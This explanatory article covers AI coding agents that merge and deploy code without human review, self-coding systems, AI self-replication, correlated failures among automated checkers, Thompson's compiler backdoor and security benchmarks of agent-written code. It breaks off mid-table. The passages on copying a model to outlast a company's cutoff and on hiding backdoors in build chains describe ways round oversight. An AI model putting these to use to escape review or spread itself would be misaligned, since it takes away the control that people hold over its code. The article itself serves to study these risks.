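# Self-Deploying and Self-Replicating Software: AI-Written Code That Goes Live Without Human Review

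## How a code change becomes a running service

Self-deploying software writes, tests and puts into operation its own code without a person approving each change. Self-replicating software makes working copies of itself on other machines. Recent interest in self-deploying software comes from coding agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (an AI model trained on text and code) that uses tools in a loop, reading and editing files and running commands and tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Engineers had automated much of the testing and installation of software long before such agents existed, but people still wrote the code and judged whether it was fit to run.

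A small change shows where those judgements are made. Suppose an online shop runs on microservices, small programs that each do one job, communicate through fixed interfaces and are released separately. The refund microservice receives an order number, checks the payment record and instructs the payment provider to return the money. It can only refund whole orders, but customers who return one of two shirts want half their money back.

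### From request to live operation

First, someone decides what to build. A manager agrees that the shop should offer partial refunds and records this as an issue, an entry in the team's shared task list. A one-line request leaves choices open, such as whether a customer can claim several partial refunds on one order and what should happen if they add up to more than the price.

The service's code is kept in a repository, a shared store that holds every version of every file. A programmer opens a branch, a separate line of work where edits don't affect the main version, and writes the new code there. The programmer also writes tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might check a 30-euro refund on a 50-euro order, but nothing requires anyone to test what happens when the same refund is requested twice.

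The programmer then proposes the edits to the team. On GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's repositories, this proposal is called a pull request, or simply "a change". According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues usually discuss the edits line by line, automated checks run against them, and the programmer then makes corrections. Once the required reviews and checks are in place, the change is merged, meaning it is accepted into the shared code base.

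Human review means that a person other than the author reads the change and can refuse it. A change merged before any person has read it is unreviewed, however many tests it passed. Reviewing and merging are separate decisions, although the same person often makes both. For example, a reviewer may approve the refund code while the person in charge of the repository holds it back until the holiday sales are over.

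Merged code doesn't affect customers until it is deployed, or put into operation for real users. A release pipeline, a series of automated steps, builds the code into a form that a server can run, tests it again and deploys it. The build also includes outside packages, such as one for rounding currencies and the payment provider's library. These packages, along with the tools and accounts the service depends on, make up its software supply chain. Someone has to decide when the new version goes live and for how many people. A careful team chooses a staged release, giving the new version to a small share of customers first and to more only if error rates and refund totals stay normal.

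A person has traditionally made four decisions about a code change: what to build, whether the code passes review, whether to merge it, and whether to release it. On some teams, the last two have long been one decision because their pipelines automatically deploy whatever is merged into the main version.

### What a coding agent can now take over

Agents have taken over the choice of what to build less than any other decision. GitHub's guide to the app for Copilot, its line of AI coding products, describes agents that write up an issue, start work from it and open the pull request, but a person asks for each step. Still, that person controls less of the decision than it seems. If the request for partial refunds doesn't say whether a customer may claim twice, the agent's code will settle the matter, and only someone who reads the code or tries the case will find out how.

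Review has changed much more. An AI reviewer is a model that inspects changes and comments on them, approves them or rejects them. For some time these tools mostly commented. Then, on 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the approvals a repository requires before a merge. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, so the shop could let Copilot approve edits to its help pages and leave the refund code to human reviewers. New edits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Five days before the announcement, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. In a post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub justifies such tools by saying that human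 reviewers cannot read every line of the growing volume of code.

When an administrator turns on AI approvals, that one decision replaces many later ones. The person who would have read the refund change no longer has to, and the administrator has never seen it. Kainan and Hershman (2026) also point out in *Agentic process evidence* that review practices developed around an author whom colleagues could question afterwards, and that no such author remains once an agent's session ends. They work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, so they have an interest in the problem, but the observation holds up regardless.

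GitHub's Agent Merge feature lets an agent merge a pull request. According to GitHub, once a person enables it for a pull request in the app, the agent reads the request, fixes whatever blocks it (failed checks, conflicts with other people's edits, reviewers' comments) and merges it as soon as the repository's rules allow. If those rules require human approval, the agent waits for it.

Agents can also release code. *The End of Code Review* describes one commercial agent, Devin, as a system that "autonomously navigates codebases and deploys fixes", but this is a single line in a list of products and does not specify who approves the deployment. The more ordinary route requires no special release feature. If the pipeline deploys every merge, an agent only needs permission to merge its code in order to release it.

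By default, a person still has to act before an agent's change can proceed. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* told users that the agent's pull requests always start as drafts and need approval from someone other than the developer who requested the work. GitHub's advice on checking Copilot's output adds that automated workflows do not run on the agent's edits until a person clicks a button, because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. A team can turn off this click requirement. The September announcement does not mention whether Copilot's approval can satisfy the human-approval rule on a change that Copilot wrote. This question matters less for agents that work in a developer's own terminal, since their edits can be submitted under the developer's name like any others.

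If the permissive settings are on and the pipeline deploys every merge, the request for partial refunds could be the last human contribution. Product documentation can establish that these settings exist, but not how many teams use them.

### Software that writes its own parts

So far, the coding agent has been separate from the refund service it changes, but researchers have also proposed building the agent into the service. *Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) defines a self-coding information system as one that meets a requirement by generating the source code of at least one of its subsystems and using that code while the system is running. The requirement may concern what the system does or how well it does it. The paper's example is a data converter. In an earlier experiment by Falcão and other colleagues, a running system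 received data in an unknown format, had a language model write conversion code, then compiled, deployed, tested and used that code. A refund service of this kind could start accepting records from a new payment provider without anyone writing code.

Their definition of a self-coding system doesn't address human approval, so a system that asks a person before using each new part could be self-coding but not self-deploying. The definition also excludes ordinary coding assistants, because they are not part of the system they modify. Software can be self-deploying whether the agent is inside the product or works with a pipeline outside it, provided that no person approves each change. In a short abstract proposing a research topic, Falcão and colleagues name reliability as the missing last step, because solutions built on generative AI often work but it is unclear when their results are correct.

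*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess, proposed computer systems that would manage themselves according to an administrator's goals, long before language models could write code. In one imagined example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. It then uses its log files to identify the module at fault and sends a report to a software developer, who repairs the module for a later upgrade. The plan let the system decide when to release an upgrade and when to undo it, but the system could not write new code. It could look for a known patch that matched its diagnosis, but if none existed, it had to alert a human programmer.

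Kephart and Chess expected self-management to reduce human error overall but to magnify the consequences of any error people made in stating the goals. The same risk applies to coding agents.

Language models can take the programmer's place, at least on a small scale. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) describes a program that adds functions to itself while it runs. When a user asks for something the program cannot do, one component turns the request into a short specification. The model writes tests from the specification and then a function meant to pass them. If the function passes, the model writes more tests aimed at the finished code, covering errors and unusual inputs. A function that passes both rounds joins the program's permanent library, and later requests can use it without a restart. If a function fails, the model tries again with a description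 of what went wrong.

Fahim and colleagues gave this program 11 tasks, five times each, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In 51 of the 55 runs, it produced code that passed tests the researchers had written by hand. Without the stage that writes tests before code, 40 runs passed. AutoGen, a general framework for building agents and the best of three rivals, passed in 17. The tasks were small (the largest existing code base had 783 lines) and independent of one another, so the experiment could not show whether a new function breaks an old one. The researchers did not assess security. They also acknowledge that one model writes both the code and the tests, and could put the same misunderstanding into each. For example, if the model took "partial refund" to always mean half of the original price, its incorrect code would pass its own tests.

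The four decisions have almost disappeared here. A user asks for a feature and never sees the code. If the code passes the program's own tests, it goes live without a separate review, merge or release step.

### Executing a decision and changing how it works

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes occupancy, which concerns who or what executes a decision, from revision authority, the power to change how the system decides. A shop could, for example, let an AI model accept or refuse every refund without giving it any power over the rules it follows. Tan's standard case is a cache, a small, fast store of recently used data that must constantly discard something to make room. A trained model may repeatedly choose what to discard, but it cannot retrain itself or rewrite the program around it. People installed the model and maintain it. Tan calls a model without revision authority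 "an expensive resident" because, in Tan's view, autonomy lies in that authority alone.

Tan ranks systems by how far an AI process may revise them:

- Self-tuning systems adjust settings inside code that stays the same. An autoscaler that forecasts traffic and adjusts its settings for adding and removing servers is an example. Its weakness is that sometimes no setting is good enough any more, and the system has no means of registering this, so performance declines without a warning.
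- Self-rewriting systems replace the code behind an unchanged interface. An agent might write a new routine for the cache after a monitor detects that the old one no longer suits the traffic. Tan attaches safety conditions to this rung, among them a tested fallback.
- Self-architecting systems alter the design, meaning the components and the interfaces between them. An AI process that merged the refund and payment services into one would belong here, and every program that calls either service would have to adapt.

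Tan calls self-architecting aspirational. Part of the difficulty is that the checks on new code refer to the design's interfaces, so an AI process that redesigned the interfaces would also alter the checks on its own work.

Each rung has a weak form, in which a person or a schedule starts the revision, and a strong form, in which the system itself detects the need for one. A team that asks an agent to add partial refunds is using the weak form, even if nobody reads the resulting code. This is easy to miss because "autonomous" in everyday use can mean either that no one asked for a change or that no one checked it.

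On every rung, people set the system's purpose, which includes what it is for and what counts as correct. Tan stipulates this as part of a definition, not as a finding about how deployed systems behave. When a request is vague, part of the purpose can end up being settled in the code, as the open question about repeat refunds shows.

Tan also insists that autonomy belongs to the loop that maintains a program, not to the program itself. A self-driving car runs fixed software on the road, which the manufacturer revises in a cycle of collecting data, retraining, testing and sending out updates. Similarly, the refund program on the shop's server may be ordinary code, and inspecting it would not reveal whether an agent wrote and deployed it without anyone reading it.

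### Rewriting, spreading and copying

Three different things go by names like "self-replicating" or "self-evolving" AI.

A system that rewrites itself in place changes its own code where it already runs. SelfEvolve does this, and so would a refund service with an agent in its maintenance loop. There may be only one copy of the service both before and after the change.

A self-replicating program puts working copies of itself on other machines, as computer worms do. It doesn't need AI or the ability to write code, since every copy can be identical. A program also isn't self-replicating just because many copies of it are running. When the shop's autoscaler starts ten more instances of the refund service before a sale, the shop's infrastructure, rather than the refund service, makes the copies on machines the shop has chosen.

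AI self-replication is narrower. It means that an AI system sets up a second working copy of itself, including the model. Copying the model is the hard part, because many coding agents are fairly small programs that send requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers. If such an agent copied only its own program to a new machine, both copies would depend on the same model, and the company could cut off both. A full copy needs the model's files, a machine that can run them, and enough setup to make the whole system work, but it doesn't need any change to the system's code.

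None of the three implies either of the others. A system can rewrite and deploy its own code for years without copying itself anywhere. A worm can spread without containing an AI model or changing any code. An AI system could in principle copy itself exactly without having permission to change anything. One system might combine them, but evidence that it can do one is not evidence that it can do another.

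## What theory says about unreviewed code

Some problems with unreviewed code can be deduced from arithmetic and logic alone. Such arguments can show that a problem must arise under certain conditions, or that no tool can rule it out, but not how often those conditions hold.

### When changes outnumber readers

Suppose a team's coding agents open 100 changes a day and its people can read 60. The other 40 are left over each day, which makes 800 unread changes after 20 working days. The team can let them wait, but a new change would then join a queue more than 13 working days long. Reviewers can skim, but if they used to spend eight minutes on each of 60 changes, reading all 100 in the same hours leaves less than five minutes for each. Or the team can merge the surplus unread.

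Because changes arrive in bursts, reviews queue up even when people can read more changes per day than are opened on average. A standard formula for queues with random arrivals and reading times gives the average number of unfinished reviews as a/(c − a), where a is the average number of changes opened per day and c is the average number people can read. If c is 60, again as an illustration, the average is one unfinished review when a is 30 and 19 when a is 57.

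When agents open more changes than a team can read carefully, the team can have them open fewer instead of letting the surplus go live unread. Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, accepts that human reading speed is fixed and argues that teams should choose a pace for each part of their code, slow for core business rules and faster for routine connecting code. Richardson, a software architecture consultant, uses "cognitive debt" to mean the widening gap between what a system does and what its team knows it does.

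The capacity argument also doesn't show how many unreviewed changes are faulty. If 5% of the 800 skipped changes were faulty, 40 faulty changes would go live, but that fault rate has to come from other evidence. It matters which changes the team skips, since a spelling correction on a help page carries less risk than a new refund rule.

Some teams leave code unread for reasons other than a shortage of reviewers. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of working in which developers run AI-written code and judge it by its results, without inspecting it line by line. Hiring more reviewers would not change this for a team that works this way by choice.

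### Supervising work that one no longer does

More reading time helps only if the readers can still judge what they read. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over work from human operators. Designers automate what they can, then ask the operator to watch the controller and step in when it fails.

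Bainbridge gave several reasons why people are bad at monitoring automated systems and taking over when they fail. Skill at running a plant fades without practice. An operator who responds to an alarm must first work out the state of the process, which someone already controlling it would know. Even motivated people cannot keep up their attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Better automation makes these problems worse, because the operator practises less and faces only the cases the controller could not handle.

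A programmer who has written refund code knows where duplicate payments tend to occur. After a year of approving an agent's mostly sound changes, the same programmer may remember less of this and have stopped expecting to find errors. The parallel with a control room is loose, though, because a reviewer can spend an afternoon on one change and can stay in practice by writing some of the code. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to expect reviewers who never write code to get worse at reviewing, but only experiments on reviewers can show by how much.

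### Two checkers with the same blind spots

A team without enough human reviewers can add a second automatic check. Suppose a share f of changes is faulty, and the first and second checkers miss shares m1 and m2 of those faulty changes. If the misses are independent, the share of all changes that are faulty and get past both checkers is f × m1 × m2. If the second checker misses everything the first one misses, that share is f × m1, and the second checker adds nothing. For example, if 5% of 1,500 changes are faulty and each checker misses 30% of the faulty ones, about 7 of the 75 faulty changes get through when the misses are independent, and about 23 when both checkers miss the same ones.

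Each checker's own record looks the same in both cases. A team needs to know how often the second checker misses a fault that the first has already missed, and can only learn this by testing the second on the first one's misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about a single checker, which can have high overall accuracy and still accept a large share of an agent's errors. In the illustration, a checker that passes every sound change and misses 30% of the faulty ones is right 98.5% of the time.

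Most real pairs presumably fall between the two cases. If both checkers have the same miss rate m, and their misses on faulty changes have correlation ρ (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the chance that both miss a fault is m² + ρm(1 − m). *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses a correlation of 0.3, which would let about 11 faults through in the illustration.

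Han's model also shows why adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. The faults that survive the first few checks are the ones most likely to fool that kind of checker, so each further check catches a smaller share of those that remain. In Han's example, half of all answers are wrong at the start and each checker misses 30% of wrong answers on average. If the checkers' errors are independent, about 6 in a million accepted answers are wrong after ten checks. With a correlation of 0.3, 1.8% are wrong. If some faults are invisible to every checker of that kind, adding more checkers cannot bring the rate to zero. Han, an independent researcher, tested the model on synthetic data, so the 0.3 is an assumption, not an estimate for code reviewers.

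The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output, in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct output on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent.

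About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, several students allowed for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and arithmetic, since an earlier experiment had exposed and removed the ambiguities in the specification. They warned that the result came from one small problem and did not make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment could justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical software needs.

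Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across tools and languages, was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

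Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop came from outvoting one very poor program, though Ron and colleagues present the drop as strong evidence for the method. That program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Even with voting, the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

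Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected solutions to 224 contest-style problems from twelve models. Voting among three or five solutions achieved a little over 40% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from one model. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest value a problem permits, where a reviewer would most want a second opinion.

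Stronger models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models scored 84% on legal questions, below the best single model's 91%. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions. Neither study involved code, but both cast doubt on treating different companies' models as independent experts.

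This is evidence against full independence, but there is also evidence against full dependence. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs that an automated theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable. When asked to look for security problems, the models recognised 70 of them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author experiment with some unverified records, found that a fresh session of the same model and a different model caught partly different planted errors. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to catch some errors that the first missed, but a team that multiplies the two miss rates will overestimate how many.

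It is hard for outsiders to tell where a given team's figure lies between 7 and 23. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely show which models wrote and reviewed a change, or which faults it actually contained. Human reviewers don't automatically do better under the formula, because people can share blind spots too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

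### No checker works for every program

No automatic reviewer can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior is faulty. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually finish. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

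No program can correctly decide, for every refund service, whether it will ever refund more than the customer paid. If such a checker existed, someone could take any program P and write a service that runs P, discards its output and, if P finishes, refunds a million euros on a 50-euro order. This service would refund too much exactly when P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P.

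Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, used a related argument in the 1980s to show that no program can detect every virus without ever flagging a harmless program. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector would be wrong in either case.

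Progress in AI won't remove these limits, since an AI reviewer runs on a computer. But they apply only to a checker that must answer correctly about every possible program. They don't prevent anyone from establishing facts about a particular program, as the theorem prover did with the 89 vulnerable ones. They also give no reason to prefer human review, because nobody expects a person to judge every possible program correctly either. The proofs assume unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states. A checker could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

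Engineers can work around the limit by restricting the language or requiring a proof with the code. If the shop's refund rules can only compare amounts, add, subtract and choose between fixed outcomes, with no open-ended loops, then every rule finishes and a checker can settle many questions about it. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical, so the team can reject any change that arrives without a valid proof. This means rejecting some sound code, which the theorem allows. A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification, so the shop could prove that refunds never exceed the price and still refund the wrong customer.

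Isolation blocks certain actions, so nobody has to predict whether the code will attempt them. For example, the payment provider could refuse any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above its price, whatever instructions the refund service sends. But the barrier only stops what it can detect, so a wrongful refund below the limit would still go through.

### When one source writes the code, the tests and the build tools

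Someone who reads the refund code carefully still depends on whatever turns it into a running service. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how an attack could exploit this dependence through a doctored compiler. A compiler is the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

The attack has two parts. Thompson first changed the compiler so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes when compiling it. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete the added lines. The compiler then reproduces both changes from clean source code, and neither the login program's source code nor the compiler's shows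 anything wrong.

Now suppose one coding agent writes the shop's refund code, its tests and the scripts that build and deploy it, and a person reads only the refund code. The build script could replace the payment library with another version, or the tests could pass despite a double refund, and the person would see neither problem. This can happen even if the agent has no bad intent. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by language models and had models write tests for them. Tests generated after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while those generated before any code caught 25%. Both figures are low because the researchers deliberately kept faults that are hard to expose, but the gap suggests that a model copies some of the mistakes in its own code into the tests.

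Unlike the secret entrance in Thompson's compiler, which no longer appeared in any source file, an agent's tests and build scripts are ordinary files in the repository, so someone who reads them may notice the problem. The danger comes from leaving them unread, or from letting the agent control tools whose workings nobody can inspect. Thompson also showed only that such an attack was possible, which is not evidence that today's coding agents plant hidden code.

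An independent check from outside the chain can break this circularity. In a doctoral dissertation on Thompson's attack, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. For the refund service, tests from someone who never saw the agent's code, or a build system the agent cannot edit, would serve a similar purpose. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than any claim that it is free of hidden code. With an agent, one would have to trust the company that trained the model or whoever checked the result.

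### Why removal time matters when code spreads

The arguments so far concern faults that stay in one service. Self-replicating programs add the danger of spread, and a simple formula borrowed from the study of epidemics describes it. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it:

R = attempts per day × success rate × days before removal

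Suppose each copy tries twice a day to install itself on another machine, with a 5% chance of success each time. If defenders remove each copy after 5 days, R is 0.5. Ten copies lead on average to five more, then to two or three, and the outbreak dies out. If removal takes 20 days, R is 2, and ten copies lead on average to 20, then 40, then 80. For the same program attacking the same machines, whether the outbreak grows or dies out depends on whether removal takes more or less than 10 days, the point at which R equals 1.

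Removal time determines whether the number of copies grows in this example because the number of attempts and the success rate are fixed. All three count equally in the formula, so halving the success rate by closing security holes would help as much as halving the removal time. But attackers set the number of attempts, and a program can easily make more. At 20 attempts a day and the same 5% success rate, defenders would have to remove each copy within a day.

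Unreviewed code can affect two of the three numbers. A worm may spread by inserting itself into software packages that other programs use, as Shai-Hulud did among JavaScript packages in 2025. If teams merge package updates without reading them, more of its attempts may succeed, and if nobody looks at the code afterwards, each copy may survive longer. Review is only one influence on either number. Automatic monitoring, for example, could find a copy within minutes on a system whose code no person has read.

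R is an average, so chance matters while there are few copies. Even with an R of 2, about one in five outbreaks that begin with a single copy would die out, if attempts succeed independently. Growth also can't continue forever, because copies run out of machines they can enter. R doesn't measure speed, either. An outbreak with forty attempts a day and removal after one day also has an R of 2, but it doubles in about a day, much faster than the one with a 20-day removal time.

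Software that deploys its own code but never copies itself to other machines has an R of zero, even if no one reviews the code. If all copies of an agent depend on a model on one company's servers, their removal time is the time the company takes to notice them and cut them off.

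## Laboratory tests of AI-written services and their security

Researchers can measure how often an agent's code is wrong on tasks they choose, though they cannot work this out from theory. They give the agent a task whose correct result they know, let it work alone and test what it produces.

### Building a microservice alone

In *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?*, Adnan, Esposito and colleagues (2026) removed one microservice at a time from four existing systems and asked an agent to write a replacement. Two of the systems are public: PiggyMetrics, a personal finance application, and Train-Ticket, a railway booking system with 41 services. The other two are private student projects. The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5, and Code Qwen with the open model Qwen3-Coder. They worked without anyone answering questions or approving commands.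 Each agent wrote three services from each system with each of two prompts in each of two scenarios, which made 144 microservices in all.

The short prompt contained the name of the service and the location of the requirements. The longer one also contained a summary of the original service, which Claude Code had written after reading the service's code.

In one scenario, the agent wrote the only service missing from an existing system. It could read everything else in the system, including the unit tests (tests of a program's individual parts) that its code would have to pass. With the short prompt, Codex's services passed 75.9% of these tests on average, Claude Code's 73.7% and Code Qwen's 50.5%. With the longer prompt, the averages were 50.3%, 63.2% and 47.2%. The original code passed every test in three of the systems and 92.3% in the fourth.

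In the other scenario, the researchers removed all traces of the service, including other services' calls to it, and gave the agent only the requirements. They then ran integration tests, in this case the tests of other services that depend on the new one. The agents' average pass rates ranged from 81% to 98%.

Adnan and colleagues report a statistically significant gap of 34 percentage points between the scenarios, but the scenarios differed as much in their tests as in their tasks, so the gap does not show that agents do better when they know less. A unit test refers to parts of the code by name, so correct code that uses different names fails it. When Codex wrote Train-Ticket's payment service from the requirements, it created a class called MoneyTransaction, while the old tests referred to a class called Money. The tests would not compile, although Adnan and colleagues judged the payment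 function correct. An integration test depends only on how the service responds to other programs, so different names do not make it fail. It may also be too lenient. On Train-Ticket, five of the six combinations of agent and prompt scored 97%, while the original human-written code scored 81.5%, so the score must reflect something besides the quality of the new service.

Neither range gives the share of services that were correct. A refund service could pass 76% of its tests and still fail the one for double refunds.

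The longer prompt's poor results have a plausible explanation in one case. Codex's version of a PiggyMetrics notification service passed all 18 tests with the short prompt but only 6 with the longer one. The summary focused on login and scheduled tasks and only briefly mentioned some converters that the service needed to store its data. Codex left them out, although with the short prompt it had read the code and found that they were needed. Across all 144 services, however, the difference between prompts was not statistically significant.

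With the short prompt, Claude Code and Codex passed 91% to 100% of the unit tests on the public systems, but only 43% to 67% on the student projects. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the public code in training. That may be right, but the gap disappeared when the agents started clean, and remembered code should have helped then too. Differences between the projects' tests could explain part of the gap.

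Agents took an average of 7.6 to 16.6 minutes per service, depending on the product, although one Codex run lasted 104 minutes. The average cost ranged from $2.98 to $13.28.

Adnan and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous generation of microservices is "not yet achievable", because correctness varies and agents still rely on human oversight. Their experiment supports the point about correctness, but no person supervised the agent in any condition, so it cannot show how much oversight would help.

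All three models also date from 2025. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, has since tested many agents on one set of tasks, each a request to add a feature to a large open-source project. According to its *AI Code Security Benchmark*, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, a pair also tested in the microservice study, produced working code for 45.3% of the tasks. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 87.2% for Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026. These tasks differ from the 144 services, but the increase is large enough to make the old pass rates a poor guide to current agents. The verdict holds up better than those rates, since more than one task in eight still ends in code that doesn't work.

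### Writing code while the system runs

The agents in the microservice study finished before any service went into use, whereas the self-coding systems that Falcão and colleagues propose would write code during operation. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* (Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind that proposal, which used small open models. A running program received the boundaries of 222 farm fields in a format based on tractor maker John Deere's and had to convert them to GeoJSON, a common map format, without human help.

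The researchers compared having a language model convert each record itself with having it write a Python function that the program then deployed and ran. They tested twelve models three times each. The best one, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, wrote code that gave the right result for 89% to 93% of the fields in three versions of the task. In a fourth version, which also required converting the area from hectares to acres, its score fell to 75%. Llama 3 had matched Qwen on the first two versions, but its score fell to about 1% on the fourth.

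When the models converted the data themselves, Qwen got at least 99% right in the first three versions, but every model failed on every field in the fourth. Generated code has an advantage here because the results had to match the expected numbers to many decimal places, which is easy for code that multiplies but hard for a model that writes out the answer.

In 92% of the failures of Qwen's code, the function ran but its output did not match the correct data. The researchers detected these errors using 222 correct answers they had prepared in advance. A live system that receives data in an unknown format has no such answers to check against. For example, a refund service that misread a new payment provider's cents as euros would not crash.

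*SAGAI-MID* (2026) describes middleware, which is software that passes data between other programs. A model matches the fields of two data formats, then writes a function to convert one into the other. The middleware compiles, validates and stores the function, then reuses it without calling the model whenever it needs to convert between the same two formats. Later conversions are therefore faster and consistent, but if a faulty function passes validation, the same error affects all of them.

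Such systems may also use a model to validate the code. In SelfEvolve, Fahim and colleagues' program that adds functions to itself, a language model reads the test results and decides whether to accept each attempt, up to a limit of six. The researchers could check those decisions with hand-written tests, which an ordinary user would not have.

These experiments measured whether new code gives the right result. They did not test whether an agent can keep a service running for months, recognise an outage or reverse a bad release, all of which a self-deploying system would have to do.

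### Code that works and is still open to attack

Code can pass functional tests, which check that a program does what it should, and still fail security tests, which check that an attacker cannot make it do something else.

BaxBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for the server side of web applications, tests separately whether code works and whether it is secure. It combines 28 scenarios, each describing an application to build, with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. After a model has written the application, BaxBench runs functional tests and then attacks the application through the same network interface that customers would use. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) explains that a solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes all the functional tests and no attack succeeds. Requiring it to pass the functional tests first matters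 because an application that does nothing would be very hard to exploit.

SusVibes applies the same idea to changes in existing software. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, searched open-source Python projects for changes that had repaired a security flaw. They went back to the version before each repair, removed the faulty feature and had an agent write a request for that feature without mentioning the security risk. This gave them 186 tasks in projects averaging 236,000 lines of code. For each task, they confirmed that the flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both.

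One task comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites, and concerns the function that checks passwords at login. Each check runs a deliberately slow calculation to slow down anyone guessing passwords. Django runs the calculation even when the username doesn't exist, so that the reply takes as long as it would for a real account. The function must also reject every attempt to log in to real accounts that have no usable password. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write a version that rejected these attempts immediately, without running the calculation.

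The answer was right, so every functional test passed. But a fast rejection reveals that the account exists, so an attacker who times the replies can compile a list of real usernames, then send targeted fraudulent emails or try passwords stolen from other sites. Tests that check only the answer cannot find this flaw. Compagna (2026) reports in *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* that in July 2026, Codex did the same task with a newer model and included a dummy calculation to even out the timing.

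### How often working code is insecure

SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share among the twelve combinations of agent and model that Zhao and colleagues tested. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. No combination produced working, secure code for more than 12.9% of the tasks.

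Zhao and colleagues infer that users who accept code once it passes functional tests will introduce a vulnerability around 80% of the time. That estimate holds for tasks like these, which are far from typical. A human programmer had originally introduced a vulnerability in all 186, so the human code would score 100% for function and 0% for security. Sonnet 4 usually made a mistake where a person had made one before, but this doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do, or how often an ordinary change is dangerous.

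Endor Labs extended SusVibes and has tested newer agents on it. The last column in the table is the difference between the two scores, which is the share of tasks that ended in working code with a security flaw. The first two rows come from the company's leaderboard and the rest from Compagna's September post.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
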